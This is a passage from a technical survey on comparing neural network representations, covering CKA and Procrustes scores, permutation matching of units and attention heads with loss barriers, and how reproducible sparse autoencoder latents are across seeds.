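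For the opposite test, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the score more than a change of seed did. CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the accuracy of a probe for movie review sentiment had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with the probe at 70% accuracy, and PWCCA at about 55%, with the probe at 75%.

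As with the replaced unit in the example, CKA hardly depended on small components in a real model, even though they carried a lot of information about sentiment.

Ding and colleagues then collected 30,480 layer comparisons. In each collection, they used the best-performing network as the reference and tested whether networks farther from it also differed more in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

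| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that punish judging by shared words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
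| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed of an image model | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

No score is best in every row, but Procrustes distance is always close to the best. The third row is the most encouraging for all the scores, because they were computed only on ordinary sentences and still partly predicted how the models would perform on unusual ones. In the last three rows, the scores give almost no information about which models will fail, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to certify a fine-tuned model by its similarity to another.

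*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests compare scores with differences in models' predictions, much as Ding and colleagues did. The other four are designed so that the right answer is known in advance. In one, a measure should rate nearby layers of a network as more alike than distant ones. The other three use groups of models whose training differed, for instance in how reliably an artificial clue in the data indicated the correct label. A measure does well if it rates models within a group as more alike than models from different groups. The test with the artificial clue comes close to a test about features, but a measure could pass it without showing which feature differs.

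A more direct experiment changed the units but kept the task the same. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In some networks, an added penalty pushed each hidden unit to specialize in one digit, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Over 20 seeds, average CKA was 0.976 both between ordinary networks and between specialized and ordinary ones. A measure that compares how units' responses relate to one another fell from 0.958 for the first comparison to 0.502 for the second. The specialized networks also did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits, with 28% accuracy against 32%, so the reorganization affected performance outside the original task.

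### How high is a high score?

Two unrelated layers can have a CKA as high as 0.8 when there are few inputs relative to the number of units. If each layer has p independent units with equal variance, and the two layers are independent of each other, their expected CKA on n inputs is roughly p/(n + p). For 4,096 units per layer, this is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000. Real layers have most of their variance in fewer directions, so the CKA expected by chance is lower, but it is rarely zero.

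Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each input's activations in one layer are paired with an unrelated input's activations in the other. They repeat this many times, set the original score to zero unless it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores, and rescale it so that a perfect match is still 1. If a researcher reports the best match among many pairs of layers, the same search has to be repeated after every shuffle. Otherwise deeper networks will seem more alike just because they have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

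The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks' representations converge as the networks grow, even between vision and language models. After the correction, the convergence in CKA and similar scores largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained. A later study, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), found that the result also depends on how the correction is done. When researchers take the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level largely set the threshold. In one family of language models, these were nearly always among the first two layers. Restricting the search to the second half of the layers restored a trend with model size in scores that had the chance level subtracted.

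Checkpoints from a single run have the same width and depth, which removes the most obvious source of these errors. The chance level can still drift, because training changes how the variance is spread over directions. Enough data and a formula that corrects for bias can make the chance level negligible. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used bias-corrected CKA with 25,000 inputs for layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units, and the CKA score after shuffling was at most 0.00054.

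However, no correction can entirely remove the bias in CKA or the squared Procrustes distance when researchers sample both inputs and units. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They also show that a related squared distance, which subtracts the two layers' tables of input similarities instead of computing the cosine between them, has an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/M + 1/N, where M is the number of inputs and N the number of units, however complicated the inputs are. Resampling the data, the usual way of estimating uncertainty, fails when the true distance is close to zero, as it probably is between neighboring checkpoints.

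Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) found in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that sampling too few units makes CCA and CKA underestimate similarity, because the principal components of the sample differ from those of the full population. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since researchers can record every unit of an artificial network.

Two papers that both report CKA may have calculated it differently. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) found 12 distinct versions of CKA in five software packages. The versions gave different results on the same data, and no simple conversion turned one into another. So we can't compare a CKA of 0.9 from one paper with 0.8 from another unless both used the same version, sample size and inputs.

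The choice of inputs may matter most. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech in 15 languages with the acoustic layout of vowels, which phoneticians can measure without a neural network. Pretrained models matched this layout better than simple sound features did, by 0.0545 on average. Choosing a different set of vowels of the same size changed this gap by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the gap itself. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed it by only 0.005. The ranking of models was stable under these choices, but the ranking of languages was not. A similarity score between checkpoints likewise describes them on one set of inputs, and adding more inputs of the same kind does not make it apply to other kinds.

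### If the layers match, do the units match?

Defenders of these scores generally accept that they describe whole layers. *POUR* (2025), which uses CKA to check whether a network has unlearned something, argues that this is a strength because the similarities between inputs are far more stable across random seeds than the coordinates of any unit. A change of seed alone therefore does not register as a change in representation. Bertram and colleagues say that their results limit the conclusions the scores can support but do not invalidate the scores.

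Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, networks whose layers match must also have matching units. If some linear map (plus a constant) relates the two networks at two adjacent layers, and the task makes use of every unit's nonlinearity, then each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other, up to reordering and rescaling. If only some units are in use, the theorem covers at least as many as the task requires.

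In the rotated layer example, units a and b and their rotated versions have a CKA of 1 before the activation function. Setting negative values to zero, as a hidden layer does, turns the original units into (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), and the rotated ones into (1.41, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1.41, 0, 0). CKA drops to 0.63, and no linear map turns one pair into the other. Two networks can therefore match linearly both before and after this step only if their individual units correspond.

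This is a good reason to compare adjacent layers rather than a single layer. But the theorem needs a linear map that accounts for every direction, including the small ones, and a high CKA does not guarantee that such a map exists. For example, checkpoints A and B have a CKA of 0.9999, yet no linear map produces c from 10a and b. The result extends to approximate matches, with weaker guarantees. It also applies to networks with few redundant units and to units with their own nonlinearity, which the slots of the residual stream lack.

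### What a score supports

A CKA close to 1, and well above its chance level, is evidence that the largest patterns of variation across the tested inputs have nearly the same geometry in both layers. This helps identify when a layer has mostly stopped changing, or which layers fine-tuning changed most. It doesn't show whether a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance is present in both layers. A feature that is active on few inputs, such as one for a rare topic or for harmful requests, can easily account for that little variance.

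A low score on an adequate sample shows that something large has changed on those inputs. The change may not affect the output, since the next layer may not use it. A feature that seems to have disappeared may also have moved to another layer, as most did in the vision transformer described earlier. Between independently trained networks, a low score can reflect noise in the training data. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) derived this exactly for simple linear networks trained on separate noisy samples of one task. With equal amounts of signal and noise, the correlation between what two networks learned was 0.17 with half as many examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.5 with twice as many. Experiments with other networks in the same paper, using a measure based on nearest neighbours,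 found a similar dip, and higher similarity did not always go with better performance on new data. Connecting part of one network to another tests function more directly, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can deviate significantly from the results of such tests.

Even a high score on any of these measures can't identify a component, because rotating one layer's activations changes which directions correspond without changing the score. The same is true of Laakso and Cottrell's distances.

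Calculating the CCA and Procrustes scores also produces pairs of directions, one from each layer. CCA gives a correlation for each pair. For checkpoints A and B, these correlations are 1 and 0, which is more informative than their average of 0.5. But when several correlations are equal, as they are between a layer and its rotated copy, the choice of pairs within that group is arbitrary. The Procrustes calculation finds a rotation that assigns every direction in one layer a counterpart in the other, even if no real counterpart exists. Between checkpoints A and B, the best rotation sends b to c, although their correlation is zero, and sending b to −c would fit equally well.

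## Can individual units be matched by reordering them?

The Procrustes calculation rotates one layer onto another, so it usually matches a unit to a mixture of many units. If we allow only reorderings, each unit is matched to exactly one unit in the other network. Because of permutation symmetry, two independently trained networks can have their hidden units in any order. *Permutation alignment* is the search for the order in which their units correspond best.

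### Choosing all the partners together

Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of three units, and we have measured how similar each unit in A's layer is to each unit in B's, for example by correlating their activations on the same inputs.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A greedy method pairs the two most similar units first, then the most similar remaining pair, and so on. Here it pairs A1 with B1 (0.9) and A3 with B3 (0.6), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.2), for a total of 1.7. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead gives 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.6 = 2.25. A1's similarity to its partner falls by 0.1, but A2's rises by 0.65.

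Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total is called the *linear assignment problem*. The number of possible pairings grows from six for three units to more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for 512 units. The *Hungarian method* finds the best pairing without checking them all. It gives each row and column a number so that a row's number plus a column's number is never less than the similarity where they meet. A pairing uses every row and column once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all these numbers. The method adjusts the numbers until some pairing's total equals that sum, which proves that no other pairing is better. In the example, the row numbers 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6 and the column numbers 0.1, 0 and 0 add up to 2.25.

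A unit's partner therefore depends on the rest of the layer. If the similarity between A2 and B1 fell below 0.3, the best pairing would match A1 with B1 again, even though A1 had not changed. Even a unit that resembles nothing in the other network gets a partner, so a pairing means little without its similarity scores.

### Units without a single partner

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, used this approach to test whether networks trained from different starting weights learn the same features. They trained four image classifiers based on AlexNet, an influential 2012 design, and correlated the units of one network with those of another over a large set of photographs. They compared the best one-to-one pairing with a looser one that matches each unit to its most similar unit in the other network, even if another unit has the same partner. In the example above,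 A1 and A2 would both be matched to B1.

For many units the two pairings agreed, and some of the correlations were close to 1. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation. Many units had no good partner under either rule. In the first layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, and the figure was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. This threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.5 means one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance.

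Li and colleagues considered that some units may lack a good match because the networks use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network covers the variety of human faces with six units and the other with five, a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. To test this, they predicted each unit's activity from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty for using many. An average of 4.7 units was enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, with a modest loss of accuracy. This suggests that small groups of units in the two networks cover the same subspace but divide it up differently. In the three higher layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, so shared subspaces have not been shown to explain the lack of good matches there.

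Two networks can compute exactly the same function even if their units don't match one to one. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a unit which replaces negative values with zero can be split in two. For example, if σ is this operation, 2σ(x) equals 2σ(0.75x) + 2σ(0.25x). Both new units have a correlation of 1 with the old one, so any choice between them as its match is arbitrary.

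### Matching by activity and by weights

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, matched units in order to merge independently trained networks. Their *activation matching* has four steps:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record every unit's activations.
2. For each pair of units in a layer, multiply their activations on each input and add up the products.
3. Solve the assignment problem with these sums as the similarities.
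4. Reorder network B's units to match, moving their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights with them.

The resulting order minimises the squared difference between the two layers' activations. Each layer can be matched separately, because reordering one layer's units along with all their weights doesn't change the activations of any other layer. Using correlation as the similarity measure worked equally well in the paper's tests, and has the advantage of ignoring each unit's scale.

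*Weight matching* needs no data. It treats two units as similar if their incoming and outgoing weights are similar, but those weights can only be compared once the neighbouring layers are in the same order. Suppose a second-layer unit in network A has weights (5, 0) from the two units below it. Network B has the same unit, but the two units below it are swapped, so its weights are (0, 5). The dot product of the two lists is 0 before we undo the swap and 25 afterwards. Matching first-layer units likewise depends on the order of the second layer, because their outgoing weights are listed in that order.

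The layers therefore have to be aligned together. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best joint order is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, which means that no efficient exact method is known. Their approximation improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with the units of both networks in their existing order.
2. Choose a layer and keep the order of all the others fixed.
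3. Score each pair of units in that layer by the dot product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights, then solve the assignment problem.
4. Do the same for the remaining layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

This takes seconds to minutes. No step lowers the total similarity, so the procedure always stops, but the order it finds may not be the best.

### What does a low loss barrier show?

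Researchers test an alignment by mixing the weights of the two networks and checking whether the mixed network still works. The two-unit network from the beginning, which computes 2σ(x) + 3σ(1 − x), shows why the order of the units matters. Averaging its weights with those of a copy with the units swapped gives two identical units with w = 0, b = 0.5 and a = 2.5. The averaged network outputs 2.5 for every x, although the network and its copy both output 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2. If we undo the swap before averaging, we get the original network back.

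The *loss* L is the measure of error that training reduces. The *loss barrier* between networks A and B is the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − λ)A + λB) − [(1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B)].

The barrier measures how much worse a mixture of two networks can be than we would expect from the originals. Networks with a barrier of about zero are *linearly mode connected*.

After matching, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between simple networks that recognize handwritten digits, or between sufficiently wide versions of ResNet, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Narrower versions still had a barrier. On the larger ImageNet collection, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. A remaining barrier doesn't prove that the units have no counterparts, because there are too many possible orders to rule out a better match.

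A barrier of zero doesn't prove that the paired units are alike either. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured the distance between the networks' weights before and after matching. Matching reduced it by only about 7% for two image classifiers with almost no barrier left, and by 18% to 20% for simpler networks. If the two sets of weights have equal length and were at right angles before matching, a 7% reduction raises their cosine similarity to only about 0.14, and a 20% reduction to 0.36.

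Their explanation is that matching aligns the directions along which each layer's weights have the strongest effect. These directions largely determine what the layer passes on, so a mixture can work well even if most of the individual weights disagree. CKA has a similar weakness, since it can be close to 1 when only the largest directions match. A unit that contributes little to the strong directions could have the wrong partner without raising the barrier. In the extreme case, two units with outgoing weights of zero can be paired in any way without affecting the output.

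A third method in *Git Re-Basin* searches for the order that directly minimises the loss of the mixture. It produced the lowest barriers in that paper, but Ito and colleagues found that its orders do not align the strong directions. Different pairings can therefore produce low barriers for different reasons. To claim that unit 12 in one network corresponds to unit 40 in another, we need to measure how similar those two units are, as well as the barrier for the whole network.

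### One order for two whole training runs

The order that aligns two networks at the end of training might also align their earlier checkpoints. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, tested this with VGG-16, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They trained two copies from different starting weights, found the best order at the end, and applied it to pairs of checkpoints throughout training. Without reordering, mixing the two trained networks raised the error rate by about 70 percentage points. With the final order, the increase was only 3 to 8 points at any time in training.

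This is indirect evidence that units keep the same roles as training continues. If units had been exchanging roles independently in each network, an order that worked at the end should have failed earlier. The evidence is weaker for the first few checkpoints, because accuracy is still close to chance, so mixing the networks can't lower it much. As with any two networks, a low barrier also doesn't rule out that some units changed places.

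Weight matching could not find a good order using checkpoints from before about epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The final order worked on those same checkpoints, so a good order existed and the method failed to find it. Weight matching relies on large weights, which take time to develop; deleting the smallest weights made no difference to it, while deleting weights at random made it worse. It also succeeded earlier in the lower layers, consistent with the bottom-up convergence that Raghu and colleagues found with SVCCA. If matched partners keep changing early in training, the cause may therefore be the matching method more than the units. Sharma and colleagues found activation matching more robust overall.

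Matches made through an intermediate network are also less reliable. When Sharma and colleagues aligned two networks to a third, the barrier between those two was much higher than after aligning them directly, although it shrank as the networks became wider. Each network can instead be aligned to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that this average may be a poor reference, because networks that are not yet aligned may work badly when averaged.

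### Has a unit changed places within one run?

Two checkpoints of the same run already share an order, so the null hypothesis is that every unit still matches its own index. If the best pairing puts the old unit 5 with the new unit 9, the response has moved even though the place has not. We can test for this as follows:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same inputs, correlate all pairs of units and solve the assignment problem.
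2. Count the units that match their own index. A random order has one such unit on average, however wide the layer is.
3. For each group of units that exchange places, calculate how much the exchange raises the total similarity compared with leaving them where they were.
4. Repeat the analysis on new samples of inputs, and disregard any exchange that does not recur.

The last step provides a baseline for how much the matching changes when it is re-estimated, since two units that respond almost identically can swap partners because of a tiny sampling error. For weight matching, repeating the search from random initial orders also helps, because the usual procedure starts from the pairing we want to test.

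A unit can match its own index even if its responses have changed almost completely. If its responses have a correlation of 0.2 with its earlier responses, the best pairing still leaves it in place as long as no exchange would raise the total correlation. The correlations are therefore needed to measure how much each unit's responses have changed, since the matching only tests whether units have exchanged responses.

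Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a related test of whether one model was built from another. They match the hidden units of the two models' MLP blocks by the cosine between their weights or activations, then compute the rank correlation between each unit's index and its partner's. For Llama 2 7B and models fine-tuned from it, the p-value (the probability of so strong a correlation if the models were independent) was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, even for Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion further tokens. Four models unrelated to Llama 2 gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60 when compared by weights.

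The order of the units therefore remains clearly detectable after much further training. However, the test's null hypothesis is that the models are independent, so rejecting it does not show that every unit stayed in place. If a tenth of a layer's 10,000 units match their own index and the rest are shuffled at random, the expected rank correlation is about 0.1, which still gives a p-value below 10⁻²². Rank correlation also treats neighbouring indices as nearly the same, although the numbering is arbitrary. If every unit's partner were one place further along, the correlation would be almost 1 even though no unit matched its own index. The share of units that match their own index is therefore a better measure of stability.

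Another test by Zhu and colleagues works even if someone has shuffled the units. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up projection. The researchers match the units once using each set and check whether the two pairings agree. They used this test to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B its developer had kept when making the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The same check could also test a single pair of units, since a match is more credible if both sets of weights produce it.

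Another test of reordering is whether it makes two related networks easier to mix. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a ResNet, changed one slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between the trained networks. Weight matching did not reduce this barrier, although it often does for networks with different starting weights. The copies had apparently learned to compute different things, rather than the same things in a different order. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a better matching method might find an order that lowers the barrier.

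Their experiment compares two branches of one run, not an earlier and a later checkpoint. Sharma and colleagues note that between checkpoints on a single path, the error often falls steadily as the mixture moves from the earlier to the later one. Reordering may then have no barrier to remove, so the individual correlations are more informative.

### Heads and the residual stream in transformers

The hidden units of a transformer's MLP blocks can be matched in the same way as those of a simpler network. Attention heads can also be reordered, but only as whole heads, and comparing their raw weights is misleading because different weights can produce the same output. How much a head attends to each token depends on the product of two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves this product unchanged, as do many more complicated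 changes. The weights that read information from one token and write it to another can also be changed in these ways without affecting the output. Theus and colleagues therefore multiply the matrices together before comparing heads. For each pair of heads, they add up the squared differences between the products that determine where the heads attend and between those that determine what they copy. They then find the pairing of all the heads with the lowest total.

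The residual stream has no separate units to pair, so aligning it requires applying the same rotation at every layer. Theus and colleagues estimate this rotation with a Procrustes calculation on the weights, then train it to reduce the loss of the mixture, a method they call *learned matching*. For two small models based on GPT-2, the barrier was 4.35 without alignment, 1.57 after weight matching and 0.41 after learned matching. The pairing of heads and hidden units stayed essentially the same during training, so nearly all of the improvement from 1.57 to 0.41 came from the rotation.

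The effect is even larger in Pythia-160M. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, kept the pairing from weight matching fixed and adjusted only the continuous changes, such as the rotation and the transformations inside heads. They adjusted both networks instead of one.

| Alignment of two Pythia-160M models | Loss barrier |
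|---|---|
| None | 6.28 |
| Weight matching | 6.04 |
| Weight matching, then learned changes to both networks | 0.18 |

The barrier fell from 6.04 to 0.18 even though every head and hidden unit kept the same partner, so a high barrier in a transformer is not evidence that the units are wrongly paired. Some pairs could still be wrong despite the low barrier, because the learned changes may compensate for them. Li and Shen report that no pair changed when they let the pairing be learned too, but they also found such pairings hard to optimise. Repeating the procedure with deliberately shuffled pairs would show how much the pairing matters. Their results also varied between model families. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, which is about the same size as the largest of these.

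For two checkpoints of one transformer run, the null hypothesis for heads and hidden units is thus that each matches the one with the same index, and the null hypothesis for the residual stream is that it needs no rotation. McCann's SAE counts against the residual stream hypothesis, because it needed a fitted rotation to work on another checkpoint of the same run. A hidden unit can therefore keep its index and its response while the direction it writes to the residual stream changes.

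## Do separately learned features match one another?

Hidden units and attention heads are parts of the network, so two checkpoints of one run have the same list of them. SAE latents, however, come from a second model that researchers train on the network's activations. Researchers can follow features through training by fitting a new SAE at each checkpoint and matching its latents to the earlier ones. But if many latents have no match, they can't tell whether the network changed or the new SAE divided the same activations differently.

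To separate the two, we can train two SAEs on the same checkpoint with different random seeds and match their latents. The number of latents that go unmatched, even though the network has not changed, is the *re-estimation baseline*.

### How many latents return on an unchanged network?

An SAE's encoder computes each latent's activity from the network's activations, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to their activity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers paired the two SAEs' latents using the Hungarian method, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had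 the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. So if an SAE fitted after fine-tuning Pythia-160M lacks 58% of the earlier SAE's features, the fine-tuning may not be the cause, because refitting an SAE to the unchanged model could give the same result.

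The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The shared fraction fell with larger dictionaries and when more latents were allowed to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match rate between SAEs with only 15 latents.

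The overlap between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. A *TopK* SAE keeps the k most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. An older design, the ReLU SAE, has no fixed limit but adds an ℓ1 penalty on total activity to the loss. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with the ℓ1 penalty. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference on layer 7 of GPT-2. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs.

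That average combines very different latents. In the table, a latent is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activity threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
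| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable type of SAE also reconstructs the activations least accurately. Training the TopK SAEs on ten billion tokens reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%.

The 30% from Llama and the 75% from GPT-2 are both average shares of latents with a counterpart in another SAE, but they are not directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test, requiring the encoder weights to agree as well as the decoder directions. Their Llama dictionary is also eight times as large as the GPT-2 one and uses activations from an MLP block instead of the residual stream. Unlike Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a partner, but this matters little because both groups tried both rules and got almost the same matches.

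Even on GPT-2, the baseline can be far below 75%. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 6 and counted a latent as retained if its activity correlated above 0.9 with that of some latent in the other SAE. An SAE trained from a new seed retained 23.0% of the latents, or 42.3% after ten times as much training. The baseline therefore has to come from the same network and layer as the comparison it supports, with the same SAE settings, amount of training and matching rule.

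### Do the recurring latents do most of the work?

An unstable latent would matter less if the network hardly depended on it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this dependence by deleting random sets of latents from the SAE's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. Deleting stable latents damaged its predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a difference in number that made up for unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns: 38.9% of their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

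Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how much deleting each one increased the network's loss. The top-ranked latents were less likely than random ones to have a match in another SAE. In five models, including GPT-2, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 latents on average had no match, compared with the 19 to 27 that would have had no match in a random 50.

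The cause was a single direction, p, that accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied. An SAE can represent p with one latent, or with two that point along (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, where q is any direction perpendicular to p. When both are equally active, the q parts cancel and only p remains. TopK favors none of these solutions as long as enough latents are available, so each seed can produce a different q. Deleting one of the two latents leaves the other's q part uncancelled, which may be why the deletion does so much damage. In four of the models, removing only the part of a latent's contribution that is not along p reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

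An ℓ1 penalty does distinguish the solutions, because a contribution of length 1 along p requires an activity of 1 from the single latent but a total of 1.41 from the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing p from the activations before training the SAE also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

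The two findings are compatible because the latents that jointly represent p make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so a random sample contains few of them. But researchers who trace circuits often start from the most important latents, and in these models those are the least likely to recur.

Some of the other unstable latents may be different ways of describing the same region of activation space. Suppose several features lie in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can produce every point in the plane with non-negative activations, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.5, so no latent has a match.

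Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents described another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did.

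However, this *subspace-level recovery* is a weak form of persistence. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large. Yeung also tried to rebuild lost latents from groups of four latents in the new SAE, and succeeded for only 12% to 15% of them. We can therefore say that a region of activation space is still in use, but usually not where a particular unstable feature went.

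### Why splitting and absorption defeat one-to-one matching

Feature splitting and absorption both happen because an SAE gains from using fewer active latents or more specialised ones. In the earlier example, one SAE has a "bank" latent that another SAE splits into a financial latent and a river latent. A latent's *energy* is its average squared activity. If all three latents point in the same direction, and 64% of the "bank" latent's energy comes from financial texts and the rest from river texts, then its co-activation is √0.64 = 0.8 with the financial latent and √0.36 = 0.6 with the river latent.

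The Hungarian method therefore pairs "bank" with the financial latent and leaves the river latent unmatched, so the river latent looks new. A threshold of 0.9 removes even the one match, although the two SAEs reconstruct exactly the same activations.

As an example of absorption, suppose one SAE has a latent for words beginning with "l", with direction g, and another for the word "lion", with direction s at right angles to g. Both are active on "lion". A second SAE can represent "lion" with one active latent instead of two if its "lion" latent points along g + s and its general latent switches off for that word. If g and s contribute equally, the two SAEs' "lion" latents have a cosine of 0.71, which barely passes the usual threshold. If g contributes twice as much as s, the cosine is 0.45. The general latents both point along g, so they match perfectly by direction, but their responses differ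 because the second is inactive on "lion".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is less fundamental than it seems. They trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. A latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest SAEs. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents per input as the largest, so limiting the number of active latents too strictly may cause some of the splitting.

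Their results also show why the SAEs at both checkpoints should be trained on the same text. Pairs of SAEs trained on different datasets shared only 26% to 59% of their directions, even with the same embedding model.

### Dividing a latent among several partners

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid forcing each latent to have one partner. Their method uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving quantities from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible:

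1. Give each latent a weight equal to its share of its SAE's total energy, so that the weights in each SAE add up to 1.
2. Set the cost of moving weight from latent j to latent k at 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is their co-activation. Identical responses cost 0, and latents that are never active together cost 2.
3. Find the cheapest way to move all the weight from the first SAE to the second, so that every latent in the second receives exactly its own weight. A small extra penalty favours spreading the weight, which makes the answer unique and easier to compute.

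Suppose "bank" has half the energy in the first SAE, and a latent for commas has the other half. The second SAE has the same comma latent and the two specialised "bank" latents. Without the extra penalty, the transport plan is:

| From / to | Financial bank (0.32) | River bank (0.18) | Comma (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (0.50) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Comma (0.50) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

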